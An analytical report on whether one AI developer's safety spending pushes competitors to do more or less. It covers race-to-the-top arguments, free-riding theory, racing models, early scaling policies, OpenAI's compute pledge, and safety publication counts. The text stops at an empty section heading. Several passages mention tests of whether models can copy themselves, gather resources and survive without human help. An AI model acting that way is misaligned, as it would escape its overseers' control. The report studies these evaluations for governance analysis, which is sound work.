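# Whether one AI developer's safety investment leads its competitors to do more or less

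## What a race to the top in AI safety means, and how to test for one

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. These companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test for, limit and respond to catastrophic risks from their models. A typical framework names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards, such as being able to give real help with making a biological weapon. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026.

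Testing, safeguards and delayed releases cost money, and a company that pays for them may be competing with companies that don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risk, warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that prioritize speed. It adds that many of the potential harms fall on third parties, which weakens the incentive to prevent them. Some developers spend the money anyway, and do so publicly. Their competitors might then copy the practice, copy only its appearance, ignore it, or rely on it and do less themselves.

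### Amodei's claim

"Race to the top" is the claim that one developer's visible safety practices push its competitors to adopt similar or better ones. The phrase reverses "race to the bottom", in which each company cuts safety because the others have. Its main proponent is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) traces Anthropic's founding to this idea and defines it as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and letting something like market pressure spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was one application. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the original policy would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones, and that these would in time become voluntary standards or inform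 laws.

Amodei describes several ways one company's safety work can affect the rest of the industry. Other companies can adopt a safety technique once somebody has published it. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee all AI companies. Responsible practices also attract good staff, which gives competitors a reason to match them. According to Amodei, many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some practice X, and Amodei asks each candidate who accepts an offer to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. All this is one executive's recollection, and X is unnamed, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding. Amodei also concedes that a company's example has more influence when that company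 is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the customer channel works only if buyers can judge safety, and that most buyers can judge a complex machine learning model no better than they can judge aviation software. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a game-theoretic model of the supply chain and finds that competition generally leads firms that build products on a language model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy also finds that the language model's supplier, a role frontier developers often fill, may invest too little because it does not capture the full value of the safety it pays for.

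Customers did seem to react in at least one case. Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. This suggests that customers notice a public stand, but it is thin evidence that they would notice better testing.

Some outsiders try to make it easier to see which companies lag on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies from A+ to F across six domains, and again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. Max Tegmark, the institute's founder, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), though he has an obvious interest in that being true. The French developer Mistral complained in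 the same article that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Which companies appear to lag depends on who designs the index.

Adler largely accepts Amodei's claim in *Don't rely on a race to the top*, agreeing that competitive pressure produces some safety improvements, but objects that pressure to be safer is different from making sure nobody acts unsafely. For a catastrophic risk, the least careful developer may matter more than the average one.

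### The free-riding prediction

Economists who study public goods would at first expect the opposite, that one developer's safety investment leads its competitors to do less. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it. If one developer publishes a method for catching dangerous requests, or prevents a disaster that would have hurt every AI company, its competitors gain without spending anything. Free riding means gaining from another developer's safety effort while making less effort oneself. Crowding out happens when one party's spending lowers what others spend on the same purpose, and crowding in happens when it raises what they spend.

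Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, set out the standard model, in which each person chooses a contribution while taking everyone else's as given. They used it to analyse how far government provision displaces private giving. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, explains the extreme case. If donors care only about their own consumption and the total a charity can spend, they give a dollar less for every extra dollar the government takes in tax and gives to the charity, so the total does not change.

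An earlier experiment, Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, found that compulsory contributions only partly displaced voluntary ones, though the theory predicted complete displacement. Andreoni and the economist Abigail Payne later analysed more than 8,000 US charities and found that private donations fell by about three quarters of the value of a government grant. Most of that fall occurred because the charities did less fundraising after receiving the grant. In Canadian data, people who gave directly increased their donations after a grant.

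One reason people may give more after someone else has given is that the earlier gift provides information. A large grant suggests that a funder has looked at the charity and thinks it good. Heutel's *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* found strong evidence in nonprofits' tax returns that government grants bring in private donations, as this explanation implies. A costly safeguard could similarly provide information to other developers, for instance that a risk is serious or that the safeguard works at a tolerable cost. Hermalin's *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998) studied the related problem of how a leader who has reasons to mislead people can still get rational people to follow, focusing on leading by example.

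Another answer is that people dislike falling short of those around them. *Endogenous Leadership in Teams* (Huck and Rey-Biel, 2006) showed that leading by example benefits a whole team when its members dislike differences in effort.

The analogy with charity fits some AI safety work better than others. Published safety research is close to a pure public good, so competitors can rely on it. A filter on one company's model is much less of a public good, because people can still take the same dangerous request to another company's model. Competitors therefore can't rely on the filter in the same way. The temptation to free ride should be strongest where safety work is easy to share and weakest where it protects a single product.

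### Models of racing

Donors to a charity are not rivals. AI developers are, and a separate line of theory begins from that fact.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing; at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

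Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Shaving a small amount ε off safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The same cut adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to loss gives the equilibrium:

```
s = µ/(e·n)   if µ < e·n, and s = 1 otherwise
```

With µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the teams know each other's capabilities, these figures rise to about 67% and 83%, because the leading team then takes only the safety precautions it can take without losing its lead.

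The model's key assumption is that the first AI built decides the whole outcome. Payoffs depend on who wins and whether the winner's system fails, and no team gains by being seen to be careful. These assumptions rule out a race to the top from the start. The model is useful for working out what happens if Amodei's channels don't exist, but it can't be used to test whether they do.

Askell and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that coming first brings a moderate advantage. They admit that even this may be false, since late movers can learn from the front-runner and often do better. To study a bad case, they also assume that companies are driven purely by profit, which they call implausible. They find a collective action problem in which every company would prefer that all develop responsibly, but each expects to gain by cutting corners.

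In an invented example, a company's payoff is 3 if it and its competitor are both careful, 0 if it alone is careful, 4 if it alone cuts corners, and 1 if both cut corners. Cutting corners is then the better choice whatever the competitor does. If the 4 fell to 2.5, perhaps because recruits and customers punished the corner-cutter, being careful would be the better choice as long as the company thought its competitor was more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Askell and colleagues list five changes that favor being careful: more trust that others will cooperate, a larger gain when everyone does, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from cutting corners alone, and a larger loss when everyone cuts corners. In these terms, the race to the top is a claim that a visible leader builds trust and that reputation reduces the gain from cutting corners.

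The two papers seem to disagree about openness. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more information raises the danger, while Askell and colleagues want developers to reveal more. They differ mostly because they are concerned with different kinds of information. A front-runner is tempted to hurry when it learns that a rival is close behind, but a developer has less to lose by honouring its safety policy when it has evidence that a rival honours its own. The first of these effects is disputed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities until release, since a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

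Fudenberg and Koh also find that two self-interested firms do not always race. They race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and holding back are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the danger is high enough, only holding back is an equilibrium. A visible example of restraint would plausibly matter most at intermediate levels, though the model does not include one.

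Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines what one developer's restraint achieves, using a model in which three companies each choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research. In Gan's illustrative scenario, racing companies get from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule stretches this to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If only one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow too when the prize for winning is large relative to the value each company keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up when the prize is smaller. With three companies, the switch comes when the prize is three times that value. This is Gan's baseline, so there the rivals do not respond to a slight slowdown. A larger slowdown does make them slow, but only part of the way.

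Gan also finds that if safety research became 25% more productive and no company changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would use some of the added safety to race faster, so the chance would fall only to 66%. A competitor could free ride in this way without cutting its safety budget.

Experimental evidence is still sparse. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. An idealised game is very different from a company's boardroom, but the results suggest that both safe and unsafe choices influence competitors, and that a safe example may have the least influence on developers who are behind.

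### A small worked model

One equation can represent both the pull of reputation and the temptation to free ride. The following illustration uses invented numbers and is not an estimate.

Developer A leads and makes safety effort s_A. Its competitor B sees this and chooses its own effort, s_B, to maximise:

```
a(s_A + s_B) − b(s_A + s_B)²/2 − c·s_B²/2 − k(s_A − s_B)²/2
```

Here a is what the first unit of safety is worth to B, whoever provides it. The number b sets how quickly that worth declines as the total grows, and c sets how costly B finds its own effort. The last term is the penalty for visibly differing from the leader: lost recruits, doubtful customers, bad press. It is the conformists' dislike of effort gaps, moved from teams to companies. Setting the derivative with respect to s_B to zero gives B's best choice:

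```
s_B = [a + (k − b)·s_A] / (b + c + k)
```

So everything about the direction of B's response depends on whether k is larger than b. If the penalty for standing apart outweighs the declining value of extra safety, B follows A upwards. If it is the other way round, B free rides. With a = 10, b = 1 and c = 2, and A doubling its effort from 2 to 4:

| Penalty k | s_B when s_A = 2 | s_B when s_A = 4 | Total effort, before and after |
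|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 4.33 → 7.00 |
| 0 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 4.67 → 6.00 |

Total effort rises in both rows. When B free rides, it cuts its own effort by a third of what A added, so two-thirds of A's increase remains. When B follows, it adds only 0.67 while A adds 2.

The penalty can also lower B's effort. If B raised its effort to follow A, it lowers it again when A cuts back from 4 to 2. And because the equation penalizes B equally for doing more or less than A, a leader that does little can hold B back. At s_A = 2, B's effort is 2.33 with the penalty and 2.67 without it. Companies probably aren't punished for being more careful than the leader, but a leader's low standard may well give the others an excuse to do less.

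Published techniques affect B's choice through its cost, c. Suppose there is no penalty, but A's published work lowers c from 2 to 1. With s_A at 4, B then chooses 3.00 instead of 2.00, which is also more than it chose before A doubled its effort. This kind of crowding in does not depend on anyone watching B.

Recruits, customers and journalists, however, can react only to what they see. Each company's effort has a visible part (published policies, test reports) and a hidden part (how hard the testers try, how much computing power the safety researchers really get). Suppose the two parts reduce separate risks and the same numbers apply to each, except that k is 3 for visible effort and 0 for hidden effort. If A raises both from 2 to 4, B's visible effort rises from 2.33 to 3.00 and its hidden effort falls from 2.67 to 2.00, so its total stays at 5.00. The changes cancel exactly only because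 of the numbers chosen, but their directions don't depend on that choice. When the penalty applies only to visible effort, the model predicts that B will copy A's visible effort and free ride on whatever outsiders cannot check. Somebody who read only the policies would report a race to the top because they would miss the fall in hidden effort.

Something like this may have happened in the chemical industry. Under a programme called Responsible Care, US chemical companies undertook to regulate themselves. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* made it a standard example of a voluntary code without penalties. Duke University's student newspaper, the Chronicle, reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that members had improved their pollution control significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, after adjustment for plant size and type of product.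 Lenox told the newspaper that the sample covered 1,500 companies. Joining required little, and the programme had no means of enforcement. Perhaps the companies with the worst prospects were the most eager to join, in which case membership did not cause the slow progress. Even so, membership was a poor guide to conduct. Askell and colleagues contrast the programme with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out inspections, is backed by a government regulator with real sanctions, and has a better reputation.

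### Five tests

A competitor might adopt a safety policy because of the leader's example, a new law or its own worries, and the policy would look much the same in each case. In its review of the RSP, Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. That timing shows that the other frameworks came after the RSP, but not that the RSP led to them. The same five questions apply to each case of possible influence between 2023 and 2026.

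1. Who moved first? A company cannot have copied what it was already doing. Publication dates are an imperfect guide, because work on a policy can begin long before anyone outside hears of it.

2. Does the content of the practice, or the competitor's stated reasons, point to the leader? Borrowed thresholds, shared vocabulary and open acknowledgement all count. When a competitor does less, its reasons matter just as much. "They have already solved this" would be free riding. "They are not doing it either" is a race to the bottom, which needs a different remedy.

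3. What other causes were at work? Andreoni gives the classic trap: after a natural disaster, donors and the government both give more to the Red Cross, so it looks as if one has inspired the other. The AI equivalent is a jump in model capability that alarms every developer in the same month. New laws and pressure from governments can have the same effect.

4. What did the practice cost? Cost can mean money, delay, lost sales or computing power. A company may copy a cheap practice for almost any reason, so cheap copying is weak evidence of pressure. The leader's cost matters as well, since on Andreoni's account a gift has to be sufficiently large before it works as a credible signal.

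5. Did the company carry it out? A published promise answers this only if somebody can check it, preferably somebody outside the company. The question applies to the leader too, because competitors may be copying a practice that the leader itself has not kept up.

Free riding is the hardest response to establish. It requires showing that a competitor did less than it would have done if the leader had not invested in safety, and companies seldom disclose that. A small safety budget does not prove it, because a company that places a low value on safety might have spent just as little whatever the leader did.

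## The first published scaling policies, 2023–2024

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, then OpenAI, then Google DeepMind published safety frameworks, and Anthropic has since counted the other two as a success of its own. But the idea came from METR, a separate nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR, then called ARC Evals, developed it during 2023.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes policies in which a developer states in advance which abilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and which would make it too dangerous to release a model or build a more capable one. The developer then tests for the dangerous abilities and stops if they appear before it has better protections. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing. Karnofsky, who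 now works at Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch" such policies.

Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September 2023, and METR published its explanation of RSPs on 26 September. In October, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a new team that would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". OpenAI published this policy on 18 December 2023 under a different name, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024.

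### How Anthropic's first policy worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it based loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic defined only one higher level, ASL-3, in detail, and promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

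A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, such as a biological attack, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left other companies' models out of the comparison with search engines and textbooks to avoid a "race to the bottom". A competitor's release of a dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to release one too.

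ASL-3 triggered two sets of safeguards. Before it could continue training, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that hackers or terrorist groups would probably fail to steal them, and states could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could deploy the model, even to its own staff, only after world-class experts had spent dozens of hours on each subject trying to extract dangerous help and failed. Anthropic also promised to detect misuse automatically and to keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

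Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It aimed to design tests that gave a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from the real threshold. A model that narrowly avoided a warning would therefore face its next test after a fourfold increase, with some margin left.

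If a test gave a warning before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training. It could resume once the measures were in place, or if closer analysis showed that the test was too cautious and Anthropic had written a better one. It could also loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### How the three policies compared

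Suppose tests had shown that a model could guide someone with basic biology training through making a known biological weapon. Anthropic would have treated it as ASL-3 and paused training unless the security measures were ready. OpenAI would have rated it "high" on a scale from low to critical. It could have continued developing the model, but it would have had to tighten security and could not have released the model until safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "medium". Google DeepMind would have written a response plan, then either paused development or release, or chosen to "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

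| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | ASL-3, through misuse risk or early autonomy | Four risk levels in each of four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Seven capability levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research |
| When to test | Every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | At least every 2x, and after major algorithmic breakthroughs | Every 6x, and every three months of fine-tuning |
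| Safeguards | Specific security and deployment measures for ASL-3 | Tighter security at "high"; other measures to suit the risk | Graded lists of measures, not yet matched to the thresholds |
| Promise to halt | Pause training or delay release if the required safeguards are not ready | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high", counting safeguards | Hold development or release, or add protocols |
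| Who decides | The board approves changes to the policy; a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | Nobody named |

The policies share a basic logic but differ in format. *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind rate individual capabilities, while Anthropic's ASLs describe the model more broadly. OpenAI said it chose separate ratings because capabilities don't all improve at the same rate and because separate ratings allow narrower, less disruptive safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI made firm promises to halt, though they set different limits. Google DeepMind made a much weaker promise, which it could satisfy by doing more testing.

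### Signs of Anthropic's influence

Some of the wording in OpenAI's framework closely resembles Anthropic's. Anthropic had distinguished the risks of "merely possessing" a powerful model, which called for "containment measures", from the risks of its "active use". Three months later OpenAI drew the same distinction, also using the terms "containment measures" and "active use". Both companies defined catastrophic financial damage as "hundreds of billions of dollars". Google DeepMind's testing scheme resembles Anthropic's even more closely, as both use multiples of effective compute, three-month intervals and a "safety buffer". METR's September post does not include these details, but METR also published sample wording for such policies and advised developers privately, so it may be the common source.

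OpenAI's own account of its reasons hardly involves Anthropic. In October it presented the Preparedness team alongside its contributions to the UK's AI Safety Summit and the voluntary commitments it and other companies had made at the White House in July. In December it recognised other organisations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" and linked to METR's post, although the wording sounds like a reference to Anthropic. In a statement for the summit, which it seems to have revised later, OpenAI (2023) said it did not call its own policy an RSP because capabilities can jump without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. Anthropic's definition of "scaling" already included better algorithms, so this difference was about the name and not what the policy covered.

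Google was more open about its influences. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the framework built on the company's own research and "follows the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", which was the British government's term. A footnote in the framework lists four sources for the approach: a UK government paper, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind also thanked only METR for its expertise on the subject. This is the best direct evidence for Anthropic's claim, and it indicates that Anthropic was one of four influences.

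Both companies had done related work before September 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold. Its first case was GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI wrote that the board had some of the features discussed in connection with RSPs, though it ruled only on releases, not on training. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. In May 2023 Google DeepMind proposed an "early warning system" for dangerous abilities, a phrase it later used for the tests in its framework. *Frontier AI regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), which employees of both companies helped write, proposed that risk assessments should inform decisions about releasing models.

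So neither company needed Anthropic's example to start testing for dangerous abilities. But before September, neither had published a document that set thresholds and committed the company to act on them.

### METR and the British government

METR's influence could explain all three policies. In September 2023 it wrote that it had been "consulting with several parties" and hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. In a footnote to that remark, it cited public discussions of the idea by a California state senator, the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan and Anthropic, but not by OpenAI or Google. Google DeepMind's thanks to METR confirm that METR advised it at some stage. If METR was proposing the idea to all three companies, Anthropic may simply have been the quickest to agree. Even then, Anthropic's example could have mattered,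 since METR would have found it easier to persuade a second company once one had agreed.

The British government also wanted such policies. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that the UK could lead an international summit on AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Sunak announced one in June, to be held at Bletchley Park in November. Ahead of the summit, the government asked leading companies to outline their policies in nine areas, with "responsible capability scaling" listed first (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). On 27 October it published links to the policies of seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government's own paper on good practice was only a point of reference that nobody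 had to follow, according to its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, but a company that refused to answer would still have stood out.

The government did not give the date of its request, so the request may even have come before Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, begins by welcoming the government's support for such policies and adds that Anthropic would like every frontier developer to adopt one. The next sentence is "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could refer to Anthropic's wish for others to follow or to the government's support. If it refers to the government's support, the same pressure helped produce both Anthropic's policy and those of its supposed followers.

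But the request can't be the whole explanation. Seven companies answered it, and according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The others published later, if at all. This also counts against Anthropic's example being enough on its own, because Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could see its policy just as well as OpenAI could. The three companies that acted early had leaders who had already said they were worried. Their chief executives had all signed a public statement in May 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

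Events closer to each publication date probably mattered too. OpenAI published its framework a month after its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Dawn noted reports that board members had criticised Altman for putting faster development ahead of questions about risk. That dispute may have affected how the company presented the board's power to overrule its chief executive, though it can't have started the work, which OpenAI had announced in October. Google DeepMind published its framework the week before the Seoul summit, where it planned to discuss the framework, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*.

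Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, because the race to the top is part of its case for building frontier models at all. It made the claim in February 2026, in a post defending a rewrite that softened its promise to pause. The only evidence it offered of influence on the two companies was the timing, "within a few months", which is fair for OpenAI but generous for Google DeepMind, whose framework took almost eight. In Anthropic's favour, it admitted in the same post that other hopes for the policy had failed, including the hope that its thresholds would produce wider agreement about the risks. It also did not invent the goal afterwards, since it was already hoping for a "race to the top" in its 2023 reply to the British government.

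### The five tests applied

Anthropic's policy probably influenced what the other two companies wrote in theirs, and may have led them to publish sooner. The evidence does not show that they would have published no policy without it.

1. Who moved first? Anthropic did, among developers, by three months over OpenAI and eight over Google DeepMind. Its lead was in publishing a policy, not in testing for dangerous abilities or in having the idea.

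2. Does the content, or the competitor's stated reasons, point to the leader? For Google DeepMind it does, since the company cited Anthropic and used a very similar testing scheme. For OpenAI the evidence is weaker: some shared vocabulary, and an acknowledgement that links to METR.

3. What other causes were at work? There were at least two serious ones, METR's advice and the British government's request, and both reached Anthropic as well as its competitors. This is the test on which Anthropic's claim does worst.

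4. What did the practice cost? It cost little at first. Anthropic's measures for ASL-2 overlapped substantially with the commitments that it and other companies had already made at the White House. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to demand "substantial effort, investment, and planning", but no model had reached it. OpenAI had to staff a team and produce monthly reports. Google DeepMind described the risks as beyond the reach of existing models and gave itself until early 2025 to put its framework into practice. Companies might copy something this cheap without much competitive pressure.

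5. Did the company carry it out? For the leader, partly: Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and Karnofsky believes that it would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very like the RSP, though he helped design such policies and now works on Anthropic's. For the followers, the first versions can't settle the question. OpenAI published its framework with a sample scorecard whose ratings were purely illustrative, and Google DeepMind had yet to decide which safeguards went with which threshold.

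## Safety budgets, staff and shared research

A safety framework requires little of a company until one of its models reaches a threshold. Assigning computing power and skilled researchers to safety immediately leaves the company with less of both for building better models. These commitments are therefore a harder test of whether competitors follow a leader, which was OpenAI in the clearest case.

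### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, eleven weeks before Anthropic published its RSP, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to be led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", according to Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024).

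The promise was smaller than it sounds, because "secured to date" fixed the amount at the level of July 2023 while OpenAI's total computing power kept growing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in its *Leading AI companies* databases that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. If OpenAI's computing power had grown that fast, the promised amount would have been 5% of the total after one year and about 1% after two. OpenAI also left the schedule vague. According to Quartz, one person told reporters that the company never settled whether the team would get "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years".

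The team seems to have received much less than either. In May 2024, Fortune cited about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its total never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the share at 1–2%, according to a summary on daily.dev. These are mostly insiders' accounts, and OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would confirm or refute them.

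Sutskever and Leike resigned that same month, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). The project was planned to run for four years and ended after ten months.

In August 2024, after the team had ended, Sam Altman restated the pledge in a looser form, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". That could include routine work such as testing and filtering products, whereas the original pledge was for research on controlling future systems. Altman's post came shortly after a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge, so political pressure is a more likely cause than anything a competitor did.

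No competitor appears to have made a similar pledge, possibly because matching it would have been expensive and would have earned little credit, since outsiders could not easily have checked it. After May 2024, competitors also had less reason to match the pledge because it had not been kept.

### What the companies disclose

Three years later, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12%. The 6% covers a single week and excludes compute used to serve customers, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%.

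The figure is lower than some of Anthropic's language suggests. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them. The figure and this claim could both be true, since a good deal of safety work depends more on staff time than on computing power. Anthropic added in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together.

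Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic also published its method so that other developers could measure the same things. By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appeared to have published a comparable safety share. Developers do sometimes respond to one disclosure with another. In November, OpenAI published the trend in its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describing this as "responding in kind". But the curve describes capability, and publishing it doesn't oblige a company to spend anything on safety.

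If more companies published a safety share, outsiders would still need to know what each had counted as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that holds up even if companies relabel their work to avoid a limit, and they would rather count some safety work as capabilities work than the reverse. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that outside auditors check the reported split of computing power. The auditors would also have to check that the company had no computing power hidden from them.

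Outsiders know even less about safety spending. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's own projections. Epoch AI's breakdown separates research compute from other compute but has no line for safety. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades what AI companies disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists computing resources among the major gaps in disclosure.

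Staff figures are almost as scarce. Olson (2026) gives a self-described rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to an anonymous summary by Mentat, the estimate was about 373 full-time safety staff at four developers, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If that is right, OpenAI had more safety staff than the other three combined, though any such count depends heavily on which jobs count as safety work.

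The Future of Life Institute surveyed nine companies for its 2026 index. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond. Of the five that did, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number for its technical safety staff, reporting "10+" in a team that works on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes.

Public job advertisements show which roles a company wants to fill, not whom it employs. Epoch AI found that the share of openings in sales and related work rose over a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. These figures don't measure how Anthropic's example affected safety hiring.

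### Safety publications by company

Publications are the only measure outsiders can use to compare companies year by year. The Future of Life Institute extended a list of safety publications started by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch. The list includes technical work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. It excludes capability research, papers on hallucination (models stating falsehoods as fact) and the model cards that accompany releases.

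| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's count rose by nine and the combined count for everyone else fell by eight, so the total rose only from 40 to 41. Almost complete crowding out would produce roughly this pattern.

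Crowding out probably isn't the explanation, though. The numbers are small, and the institute took over the list partway through 2025, so the standard for inclusion may have changed. OpenAI's count also fell after it lost many safety researchers, some of them to Anthropic, and their later papers don't count toward OpenAI's total. Crowding out also fits the first five months of 2026 badly. Anthropic's competitors published 16 pieces, a rate of about 38 a year, up from 21 in 2025, while Anthropic stayed close to its 2025 rate.

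### Researchers who changed employer

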